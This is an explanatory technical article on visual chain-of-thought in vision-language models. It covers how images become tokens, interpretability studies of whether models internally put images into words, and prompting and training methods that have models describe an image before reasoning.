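# Visual chain-of-thought: putting an image into words before reasoning about it

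## What does it mean to put an image into words before reasoning?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. Asked a question about a photograph, chart or scanned form, it can give only the answer, or it can first write intermediate text and use that to reach an answer. The model puts the image into words before reasoning when this intermediate text begins by stating what the image shows. A common name for this is visual chain-of-thought, though researchers also use the name for several other things.

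The idea comes from text-only language models, which became much better at arithmetic and at questions that chain several facts together when they wrote out the steps before answering. Images make this harder because the model must first read the numbers from the picture, whereas a word problem states them in the text. All the reasoning that follows depends on whether the model read them correctly.

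### How an image reaches a language model

A language model works on a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and uses the whole row to predict the next token. An image has no tokens to look up, so the model needs another way to get vectors for it. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which a vision encoder turns the image into vectors and a small network called a projector converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image vectors, describes this as the design of most current models.

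*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models that Google released in 2025. The system cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 64 rows of 64 squares, or 4,096 in total. Each square, called a patch, measures 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder, trained beforehand to match images with captions, produces one vector per patch. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 by 16 grid, and the projector, here a single linear map, brings these 256 vectors to the width of the language model's own. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

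The visual tokens then take their place in the row beside the text tokens. With $p_i$ for a visual token and $e_j$ for the vector of a text token, the input is

$$[p_1, \ldots, p_{256}, e_1, \ldots, e_n].$$

In Qwen2.5-VL, a widely studied open model from Alibaba, the image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. From here on the model does what language models always do. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, write the probability of an output of $T$ tokens as

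$$p(y_{1:T} \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is the visual tokens, $x$ the tokens of the prompt, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written before that step.

The visual tokens $v$ appear in every factor of this formula, so the image stays in the context however long the model writes. Each factor also includes $y_{<t}$, the model's own earlier words, which grows as the model writes. Each new word can draw on both the image and the earlier words, but the formula doesn't specify how much each counts. Yang, Naharas and colleagues see a weakness here, because long stretches of text may come to overshadow the visual information.

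A small network can be enough to connect an image encoder to a language model. Krojer and colleagues froze both and trained only a three-layer projector between them, using pairs of images and captions, so that the language model would predict the words of each caption. The resulting models wrote passable captions, which an automatic judge scored at 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for an off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL. Developers of full-scale models usually train more than the projector. Alibaba's team, for example, also updated the encoder and language model of Qwen2.5-VL.

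Some models have no visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies designs that feed projected image patches straight into the language model, which must then learn to process images from raw pixels. These designs needed more training compute than encoder-based models throughout the range tested, though the gap narrowed with scale. With or without an encoder, the language model takes in a sequence of vectors and outputs words.

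Detail can be lost before the model writes its first word about an image. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that when an image is large or far from square, the fixed input size makes text unreadable and small objects disappear. To address this, Google cuts such images into crops and encodes each one separately.

### Answering at once and answering in steps

Write $M$ for the model, $I$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the answer. Direct answering is then

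$$a = M(I, q).$$

The model gives its answer with no written steps before it. In practice a short instruction brings this about. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), which compares the two modes, uses the words "Please generate the answer directly". Chain-of-thought (CoT) adds a stretch of text $r$:

$$(r, a) = M(I, q, \text{prompt}).$$

Here the prompt tells the model to reason before answering; in *Look Light, Think Heavy* it includes the phrase "Let's think step by step." The network and the image are the same in both cases, and only the text before the answer differs. The order matters because $a$ can depend on $r$ only if $r$ is already in $y_{<t}$. An explanation that the model writes after its answer may be good, but it cannot affect that answer.

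$r$ begins with a description $e$ of what the image shows, followed by a derivation $d$ that works from that description, so the full output is $e$, $d$, $a$, in that order. Ordinary step-by-step prompts do not enforce this split, so a model may mix observation with calculation, or start calculating with numbers it never wrote down as observations.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, keep the two apart, and their definition of what a description has to contain is a useful one. For a given question, the visual facts $z$ are the items in the image that suffice to determine the answer. The correct answer is then

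$$a = \varphi(q, z),$$

with $\varphi$ standing for the operation the question asks for, such as adding. Once $z$ is right, nobody needs the image any more. This also means that a good description can be short. It can leave out the colour of the bars if the question concerns their height, while a long and fluent caption that leaves out the heights is no use at all.

### One chart, written three ways

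Take a bar chart with two bars, A at 37 and B at 52, and the question "What is the sum of A and B?" (The numbers come from an illustration by Wang and colleagues.) Under direct answering the model has to produce 89 straight away. With a written description it first records the two heights, for instance in prose:

> The chart has two bars. Bar A reaches 37 and bar B reaches 52.

Or as a table:

| Bar | Value |
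|---|---|
| A | 37 |
| B | 52 |

Or as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```json
{"bars": [{"label": "A", "value": 37}, {"label": "B", "value": 52}]}
```

The derivation, 37 + 52 = 89, is the same in each case, and all three versions contain the same visual facts. The table ties each label to its value by position, the JSON by syntax, and the prose only by grammar. This difference hardly matters for two bars, but it might for forty. For a photograph, the counterpart of the JSON is a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the image, their attributes and the relations between them.

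Suppose the top of bar B lies between the gridlines at 50 and 60, and the model reads it as 57 instead of 52. It then calculates 37 + 57 = 94. The addition is correct, but the answer is 5 too high because the reading was. The effect of a misreading depends on the question. This one would change the difference between the bars from 15 to 20, but it wouldn't change the answer to "Which bar is taller?" Errors can also cancel out. A model that reads the bars as 39 and 50 still gets the correct sum of 89. So a correct answer doesn't show that the description was accurate, and Wang and colleagues found correct answers that rested on wrong visual facts.

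A rough calculation shows why an error of this size is easy to make. Suppose the chart fills Gemma 3's input square and the axis from 0 to 100 takes up 800 of the 896 pixels. One unit on the axis is then 8 pixels high, and one visual token covers 7 units. The tops of a bar at 52 and a bar at 57 can therefore fall within the same token. The model may still be able to tell them apart, since the token's vector may well encode where inside its square the bar ends. But the model has to recover the height from that vector, without access to the pixels.

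After the model wrongly writes 94, whatever information the visual tokens hold about bar B's height is still in the context. The error reaches the answer only if the model then fails to correct it from the image.

### What words keep and what they lose

Numbers, names and categories can be put into words with almost no loss. Adding two numbers, finding the larger or looking one up by its label then becomes a text problem, which language models handle well. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a chart's content often reduces to symbols, after which the prediction depends mainly on language and reasoning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Thoughts*, compare the image to a computer's slow external storage and the written description to a cache, a small, fast store for whatever the next steps need. The comparison is loose, because a VLM can attend to its visual tokens at every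 step, just as it attends to its words. The description plausibly saves the model from having to pick two bar heights out of 256 vectors a second time.

Exact position, shape and texture are much harder to put into words. "Upper left" covers a quarter of the picture. Coordinates are precise, but somebody has to measure them first. "Rough" fits sandpaper and tree bark equally well. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a jigsaw, where people picture how two fragments would fit rather than describe each candidate in words. One can always add more words, but *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), which discusses models that plan a picture before drawing it, argues that for many spatial relations a faithful description becomes too long to be useful.

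Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, using 546 problems that people tend to solve by sketching, such as following a die as it rolls across a board and adding up the faces that land downwards. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, solved 16.5% of them directly, 17.2% with a written chain-of-thought and 25.9% when the researchers supplied hand-made intermediate drawings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same year, written reasoning lowered the score from 16.9% to 13.8%, and the drawings raised it to 18.9%. The drawings give away part of the solution, so the gain is not purely due to their format, but text prompts that the team wrote to match the drawings helped less. The researchers chose problems that are hard to put into words, so we can conclude little from these scores about bar charts.

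Verbalising can hinder people too. Describing a face can make it harder to recognise later, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, compares this to the way some VLMs write down a spatial relation wrongly but answer correctly when they write nothing first.

### One name for several methods

Papers use the label "visual chain-of-thought" for different methods, which makes the literature hard to search. In *Visual CoT*, Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) use it for locating the relevant part of an image with a box before answering. Their dataset pairs 438,000 questions and answers with such boxes, and only about 98,000 of those items also include written reasoning steps. Their model outputs the coordinates of a box, the system crops the image there and encodes the crop, and the model answers from the original and the crop together. *Thinking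 with Images as Continuous Actions* (2026) still uses the label this way. Zhou and colleagues use it for intermediate pictures and sketches. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025) has the model reason through continuous vectors that don't have to be turned into words or pictures, and it classes an earlier method called Visual CoT as reasoning in text.

Yang, Naharas and colleagues use a single label for all these methods and divide them by kind. In the text-only kind, the model describes what it sees in the image and reasons from that description. In the tool-augmented kind, it draws boxes, crops or sketches, and in the latent kind, it passes visual information along as vectors. Other researchers use separate names. Cheng and colleagues distinguish textual chain-of-thought from interleaved multimodal chain-of-thought, which mixes images into the reasoning. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal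 Reasoning* (2025) contrasts "thinking about images" with "thinking with images". In *Revealing the Seen, Imagining the Beyond*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues use "image-grounded chain-of-thought" for written reasoning that alternates with visual updates.

From here on, we use "visual chain-of-thought" to mean a chain-of-thought that is written entirely in text and first states what the image shows. We refer to boxes, crops and generated pictures by those names instead.

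### Three ways to fail

The model can write a false description, such as giving bar B a value of 57 when the chart shows 52. It can also follow its written text even when the image, which is still in its context, contradicts it. Zhang calls this text lock-in, and in this example it leads the model to answer 94 instead of 89. Finally, the model can answer from patterns in the question without using the image. If the bars were labeled "yes" and "no" and showed percentages of a vote, it might answer 100 because such shares usually add up to 100, even though these add up to 89 because some voters abstained.

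## Does a model turn an image into language internally?

A VLM that answers "89" straight away writes no description, but it might still form something like one internally and work from that. One reason to think so is that its visual tokens pass through the same network as its words, and that network learned most of what it does from text. If so, a prompt that asks for a written description would mostly make an existing step visible.

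There is good evidence that many visual tokens resemble the vectors of words that fit the image. There is much less evidence that the model's answers depend on this resemblance, and hardly any that the model uses words in the computation it doesn't write out.

### Four ways to look inside

A language model is a stack of layers. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, has 32. Each layer updates every vector in the row. An attention step mixes in information from other positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called the hidden state, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$. For a visual token, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the projector's output.

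The simplest way to put a word to such a vector is to find the nearest entry in the model's own vocabulary. If $w$ is the stored vector of a word, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine

$$\cos(h, w) = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, uses the other end of the model. It takes the matrix that normally converts the last hidden state into scores for the next word and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The top-scoring words are roughly what the model would write next if it had no further layers. This works best late in the stack, where the vectors are already close to their final form.

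A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to recover a property of the image, such as an object's colour, from a VLM's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new images, the hidden states contain that information in an accessible form, but the VLM itself may not use it.

These three tools don't alter the model, so their results are correlational. A causal intervention changes the hidden states and lets the model continue running. In patching, researchers copy hidden states from a run on one image into a run on another. In ablation, they remove a component or block a connection. If the model's answer changes, that answer depended on what they altered.

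### The words nearest to a visual token

The words closest to a model's visual tokens can be nonsense at the input. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) built a LLaVA-type model on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. The closest words to its visual tokens at the input included strings such as "_DM" and "_status", with cosines of about 0.1. At the output, the logit lens gave "tail" and "belly" for the right parts of a cat. Because the model had not been trained to label patches, the researchers concluded that the language model itself gradually translates visual tokens into text. They chose which patches to show and picked two of the top three words for each, so their examples show that such matches occur but not how often.

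Stored vectors for single words may be the wrong comparison for visual tokens. The stored vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, and the hidden state at that position takes some layers to reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money. A visual token has already been through an encoder that relates each patch to the rest of the picture, so it might resemble a word in a sentence more than a word in a list.

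Krojer and colleagues built on this idea in 2026 with a method called LatentLens. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers, keeping up to 20 versions of each vocabulary item per layer. They then compared each visual token with all the stored vectors and took the five closest. For a patch of a church tower, one of the five was the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

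To score the matches, the researchers showed GPT-5 the five words and the image, with a red box around the token and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on 84% of the 1,020 cases they also labelled by hand.

Across 15 VLMs and all the layers examined, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the nearest vocabulary entry and 24% with the logit lens. Nine of the models were built for the study by combining three language models with three encoders and training only the projector. In these nine, the share of tokens interpretable with LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across layers. It was high even with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. The six off-the-shelf models varied more, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

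The scoring is fairly generous, since a word could count as a match if it named a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. In a breakdown over ten of the models, 65% of the matches named something visible in the patch itself. Still, chance explains little of the 68%, since the share was about 12% when the team tested a projector after only 100 training steps.

LatentLens also shows which layer of the language model the best matches come from. Unexpectedly, visual tokens at the input tended to resemble words that had already been through several layers, often 8 or 16, rather than words at the input. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six off-the-shelf models.

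This largely explains the nonsense words that Kim and colleagues found. In the Qwen2-based models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the nearest vocabulary entry also fitted less than 20% of visual tokens, while LatentLens did well on the same vectors. So a poor match with the vocabulary doesn't show that a visual token is far from language, and a better match nearer the output doesn't necessarily mean that the model has translated anything.

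Models also differ in where they receive visual information. Some recent VLMs add visual vectors again at deeper layers, a design known as DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the input and the deeper layers different versions of a photograph, with one object recoloured from red to blue. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65–74% of the answers about its colour, while recolouring it only at the deeper layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring it at the input changed 5% of the answers, and recolouring it at the deeper layers changed 63%. A lens applied only to the input of that model would miss most of the information that determines its answers about colour.

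### From a nameable vector to a computation in words

Being able to describe a vector in words does not show that the model computes with words. LatentLens is correlational, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied whether its interpretations affect what a VLM does.

Every visual token has a nearest neighbour, but the two may not be close. In several of their models, the cosine between a visual token and its best match at layer 16 clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. A cosine of 0.4 means that the word's direction accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the visual token's squared length. The other 84% is perpendicular to that word, and the model can use it. A neighbour can also be uninformative. In November 2026 the team reported that in three of the off-the-shelf models, a few stored vectors had been the nearest neighbour of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed.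 Correcting for this raised the share of interpretable tokens to roughly 50–80% across all layers, so the artefact had made these models look less language-like than they were.

The matched words are also rather coarse. Nearly half were nouns, and less than 1% were words for shape and texture. In the bar chart from the previous section, a visual token at the top of bar B might well lie closest to "bar" or "graph". That match would count as interpretable, but the answer depends on the bar's height, 52, which the model would have to get from some other part of the vector. Written text in an image is an exception, because the closest matches were often the written words themselves.

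The resemblance to words also depends on how the projector is trained. When the team trained one on a different task, identifying whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and the remaining matches were a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". Training a projector to help a language model write captions probably encourages vectors that resemble words, but other training may not.

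Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a causal test in *BASIC*. They replaced every visual token with the vector of its nearest vocabulary word and asked the model to describe the image. For a photograph of a clock tower, the model still described a large stone building with a prominent clock, but it left out the trees and two people that appeared in its normal description. A grid of single words can therefore be enough for a passable caption. This is one example, however, and the model may work differently when it has the full vectors rather than only words.

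### From layer to layer

If the language model translated the image into language step by step, its visual tokens should change considerably from layer to layer. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) followed 1,024 visual tokens per image through PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model with 18 layers, and found that they hardly changed at first. The cosine similarity between the tokens' vectors in consecutive layers stayed high through layer 10, then fell gradually to about 0.91 by layers 14 and 15. At layer 7, the vectors at text positions changed sharply while the visual tokens barely changed. The team interprets this as the model first processing the text and only then retrieving what it needs from the image.

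In a patching experiment, copying the visual tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 hardly changed the model's predictions. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same operation on the text positions. This result is causal, but it has two possible explanations. The visual tokens may have had nothing left to gain from the layers in between, or the model may already have extracted the relevant information from them, so that late changes no longer mattered. Copying the same early states into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits the second explanation better. However, attention to the visual tokens peaked at layer 16, which suggests that the model was still using them. The experiments covered only 100–200 images, and most used a single simple question about the number of objects.

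How much visual tokens change inside the language model varies between models. In the VLMs that Krojer and colleagues trained with a frozen language model, they changed little, and their cosine similarity to their input state often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers had trained the language model on images too, the same measure fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. Kim and colleagues found that processing visual tokens inside the language model can matter a great deal. They trained versions of their model in which visual tokens could not attend to anything inside the language model. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average on chart and text-reading benchmarks dropped from 27.4 to 10.7, but with the 7B version it fell only from 31.8 to 27.6. The language model therefore does some of the visual processing itself, at least when training allows it, but the experiment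 doesn't show whether that processing translates the image into words.

Several studies describe the layers as a series of stages. The clearest example is Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*. They showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs, asked "Does this image show an animal?" and trained a probe at each layer to identify the breed from the last token of the prompt. Then they varied the question and watched where the probe failed. Changing "show" to "feature" cost it about 40% of accuracy at layer 13 but did little in layers 1–4. Asking for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no had its main effect after layer 15. From this they derive four stages:

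| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Relating it to the wording of the question | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Settling on an answer | 12–15 | about 10–20 |
| Preparing the output format | 16 onwards | 21–28 |

The data don't fully support the names of the stages. The probe classified dog breeds, which the question never asked about. A drop in its accuracy shows that the wording changed the hidden state in ways that affected this classification. It doesn't show that the model reasons in layers 12–15, or what form any reasoning there takes. All the evidence is correlational and comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

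### Which vectors the answer depends on

Patching can show where the model gets the information for its answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images that called for different answers to the same question. They ran the model on the first image, replaced some of its hidden states with those from the second, and measured how far the model moved towards the second image's answer. If the model gives that answer with probability $p_1$ on the first image, $p_2$ on the second and $p_{\text{patch}}$ after the replacement, the score is

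$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}.$$

A score of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and 1 that it did as much as swapping the image itself.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the path from image to answer depended on the task. Researchers replaced the hidden states at all the question's word positions with ones carrying information from a different image, and left the visual tokens unchanged. When the model had to name an object, its answer followed the visual tokens in 97% of cases with natural photographs. Its answers about the relative position of two objects followed the question's word positions in 91% of cases. For spatial relations, then, visual information moves into the question's word positions before the model uses it. The main findings also held in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5.

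The result shows that the model compares two objects mostly at the question's token positions. In models that put the image before the question, as LLaVA does, this is because each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the visual tokens never receive any information about the question. The result does not prove that the model describes the image internally in words. A position that belongs to a word can hold any vector, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the vectors there encode a sentence such as "the cup is left of the plate".

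When the researchers in the same study blocked the last position from attending to the image, accuracy barely changed, even for naming objects, where patching had shown that the model normally uses this connection. The model had switched to the other route. Ablating a component can therefore show what a model can do without it, but reveals little about what the model usually does.

Information about an object can also sit in visual tokens outside the patches that show it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with two coloured squares side by side. Swapping only the squares' visual tokens did not reliably reverse the model's answer about their order, but swapping them together with the strips of background around them did. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) similarly found that the visual tokens with the most influence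 on an answer often lie outside the relevant object. A word list made from the patches would label such tokens "background" or "wall", although they carry part of the answer.

Some of the information that probes detect does affect a model's answers. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) covers questions about diagrams of nodes and edges. Where probes could read a property well, the researchers replaced the hidden states with their average over the whole dataset. Accuracy on node colour, node shape and edge colour then fell in all four models. For some other properties, accuracy was already close to chance, so the test was inconclusive.

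### Seeing the parts and combining them

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, used probes and interventions on the same questions, with four recent open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They generated simple scenes to test four separate judgments: the colour of a marked shape, which side has more dots, where one object is relative to another, and what shape is partly hidden. Without any written reasoning, the models averaged 87–91%, against 31% for guessing. A fifth task combined these judgments by asking which side of a partly covered scene contains more red circles. On that task the models averaged 58.6%, against 50% for guessing.

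Each scene had a partner that differed only in the feature that decided the answer. Replacing one image's visual tokens with its partner's in the early or middle layers shifted the model's scores towards the partner's answer more often than a control replacement did. In late layers this advantage became unreliable, yet probes could still read some of the same properties there, so late visual tokens can evidently carry information that the model no longer uses. Each combination of model and task had only 18 to 75 pairs.

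For the combined task, the researchers required correct answers on both images of a pair, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The models scored 21.0% when they answered directly and 61.8% when they reasoned in writing first. A probe could not reliably find the combined answer in the models' hidden states before they started reasoning, but the answer became readable as they wrote more. If these models do form a language-like account of the scene before they write, they can't simply read off from it which side has more red circles. The higher score doesn't prove that the models needed words, though, because every written token also gives the model another pass through all its layers.

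The model could often give the right answer well before it stopped writing. Xu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at several points and asked for an answer each time, and many of the shortened texts were already enough to get the right one. They then trained a small linear detector to predict from the model's hidden state whether stopping at a given point would produce the right answer. The detector ran every 256 tokens, and once its score passed a threshold, the system ended the reasoning and requested the answer. On MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, this cut the average reasoning by 79.1%, from 1,650 tokens to 345, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.8%. On RealWorldQA, which has 765 questions about photographs, the reasoning was 74.5% shorter and accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.3%.

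The results by model on MMStar suggest a more mundane explanation than that most of the reasoning was useless or even harmful. The last two columns give the change in the number of correct answers, split by whether the model, when left alone, had finished its reasoning within the 6,144-token limit.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy (%) | Unfinished | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,041 → 255 | 64.9 → 64.9 | +96 | −95 |
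| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,951 → 255 | 66.9 → 69.9 | +121 | −76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 753 → 585 | 58.1 → 58.7 | +20 | −11 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,854 → 286 | 56.9 → 65.8 | +100 | +33 |

Most of the improvement came from questions on which the model would otherwise have run out of tokens. On questions they would have finished, three of the four models lost correct answers by stopping early, so some of the text that the detector cut had been helping them answer correctly. The detector also needs training on questions with known answers, separately for each model and benchmark.

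### Spatial reasoning without an image

A purely textual account would be in trouble if models relied on visual representations even for problems stated in words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for this in ten model configurations. They took the average text vector $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and the average visual vector $\mu_{\text{visual}}$ and computed the direction that separates them:

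$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}} \rVert}.$$

They then gave the models text-only problems and removed this direction from their hidden states, replacing $h$ with $h - \alpha (h \cdot v)\,v$, where $\alpha = 1$ removes it completely. In Chameleon-7B, a 2024 model from Meta, accuracy on following navigation instructions on a grid fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar language model without image training, lowered grid accuracy by only 2 points. So Chameleon used something it had learned from training on images to solve spatial problems in plain text.

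This is causal evidence against the idea that everything visual ends up as ordinary language inside the model, though how strong it is is less clear. No images were used during testing, so the experiment doesn't show how a VLM handles a chart or a photograph. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the representation resembles a picture. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, removing the direction at the main setting also lowered the score on a set of arithmetic word problems by 53.6 points, so the effect was hardly specific to spatial tasks. In the Qwen family, part of the effect was present before any image training. When the team removed a direction taken from the vision-language counterpart of the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model lost 18.5 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task. Some of what looks visual in that family may therefore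 have come from text.

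## How are models made to describe an image before reasoning?

The simplest way to get a model to describe an image is to ask it to. Researchers have also trained models to write descriptions, used a separate model to write them, and rewarded models for descriptions that lead to correct answers. As before, $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $e$ the description, $d$ the derivation, $a$ the answer and $a^*$ the correct answer.

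These methods differ in whether the reasoning model still has the image or only the description. A model with only the description cannot detect a misreading of the image.

### Rationales written without the image

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained small language models on ScienceQA, a set of 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions. Some questions have pictures, and the set includes written explanations, or rationales, that a model can learn to imitate.

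In the first experiments, which left out the pictures, a model with about 200 million parameters got 81.63% of the questions right when it answered directly, but only 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first. Accuracy was about the same, at 69.68%, when it wrote the rationale after the answer. A rationale written after the answer can't affect it, so much of the loss probably came from training one small model both to write rationales and to answer questions. Training a separate model for each task raised accuracy to 78.57%, still below direct answering.

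The team then read 50 of the two-stage system's errors and found invented content in the rationales of 28. One of the questions was whether two magnets in a picture would attract or repel. In the training data, the rationale for such a question states which poles face each other. The model had learned to write that sentence but could not see the picture. It wrote that two south poles were facing each other and concluded that the magnets would repel, although the picture shows a north pole facing a south pole.

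Zhang and colleagues settled on a method called Multimodal-CoT, which gives image features to both models. The first model takes the image and the question and writes a rationale. The second takes the image, the question and the rationale and gives the answer. The first learns to imitate human-written rationales, and the second learns to reproduce correct answers. Accuracy rose to 85.31%, and 17 of the 28 errors with invented rationales disappeared. Direct answering with the same image features reached 82.62%, so writing a rationale first now helped by 2.7 points. With a caption of the picture in place of the features, accuracy was only 79.37%.

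### Asking for a scene graph

Larger VLMs can describe an image without special training, so a prompt may be enough. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, wanted to correct a known weakness of the VLMs of that time, which tended to register the objects in a picture but not how they relate to each other. Their method calls the same model twice:

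$$e = M(I, q, \text{graph prompt}), \qquad a = M(I, e, q).$$

The first prompt asks for a scene graph in JSON. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), which reuses the method, prints the wording. The graph should cover only what is relevant to the question. For a photograph of a desk and the question "What is the blue mug standing on?", a suitable graph would be:

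```json
{
  "objects": ["mug", "books", "laptop"],
  "attributes": {"mug": ["blue"], "books": ["stacked"]},
  "relationships": [
    ["mug", "on top of", "books"],
    ["books", "left of", "laptop"]
  ]
}
```

The first call includes the question, so the model can leave irrelevant objects, such as the curtains and the lamp, out of the graph. The second call includes the image and the graph, with an instruction to use both.

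Mitra and colleagues tested this on Winoground, where a model has to match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a bottle in water" and "water in a bottle". LLaVA-1.5-13B got all the matches in a set right 17.3% of the time without the method and 22.3% with it. For GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM of 2023, the figure rose from 33.5% to 43.3%. Much of this gain doesn't seem to need a graph, since an ordinary "think step by step" prompt took GPT-4V to 41.0% and LLaVA to 19.8%. On SEEDBench, a broader test, the graph raised LLaVA's accuracy from 68.2% to 69.7%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 66.7%. The smaller 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 gained nothing on average from the graph.

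Scene graphs can also be used to create training data. In *SceneAlign* (2026), a model writes good reasoning chains from a scene graph, the image and the correct answer, and bad ones from a scene graph and the question alone. VLMs are then trained to prefer the good chains.

### Turning a chart into a table

Charts are a convenient case because most of them were made from a table. *DePlot* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) trained a model with 282 million parameters to turn a picture of a chart back into its table, written as plain text with a vertical bar between cells. The training data paired about 516,000 charts, some synthetic and some real, with their true tables. A text-only language model then receives the table, the question and one worked example, but not the chart itself.

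To score the tables, the team treated each one as an unordered set of entries, each with a row label, a column label and a value. After matching the predicted entries to the true ones, they scored each pair as

$$s = (1 - D_{\text{label}})(1 - D_{\text{value}}),$$

where $D_{\text{label}}$ measures how much the labels differ in spelling and $D_{\text{value}}$ is the relative error of the number. Errors above a set limit count as total. In the bar chart from the first section, reading 57 instead of 52 is a relative error of 5/52, or 9.6%. If that is within the limit, the entry still scores 0.90, although the sum of the two bars comes out wrong. DePlot's tables scored 94.2 out of 100 on charts like those in its training data and 78 on ten charts from an unfamiliar source.

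On the human-written questions in ChartQA, a benchmark of real charts, the combined system answered 67.6% correctly. The best earlier system, which developers had fine-tuned on thousands of examples, reached 38.2%. The gain also depended on which language models used the tables. With the same tables, GPT-3 scored 36.5% and Google's FlanPaLM scored 57.8%. The combined system reached 67.6% by taking a majority vote over ten written solutions from FlanPaLM and ten short programs from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

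On PlotQA, a set of automatically generated questions, the fine-tuned system did better instead, scoring 91.5% against 66.6% for DePlot's system. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. The fine-tuned system had learned the templates behind the questions, and many questions asked about colour, shape or direction, which the tables leave out. They illustrate the missing information with a ChartQA question that compares an average with "the highest value of the gray bar". The table listed every value but no colours. FlanPaLM picked the highest bar of another colour but happened to get the right answer.

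### One model reads, another reasons

Prism extends this division of labour to images of any kind. In the system that Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Prism*, built, a VLM $M$ describes the image and a text-only language model $L$ answers:

$$e = M(I, \text{instruction}), \qquad a = L(q, e).$$

Neither model needs further training. The instruction can be a generic request for a description of the image's basic elements, or it can be specific to the question. In the second case, $L$ first reads the question and writes an extra instruction about what the description should cover.

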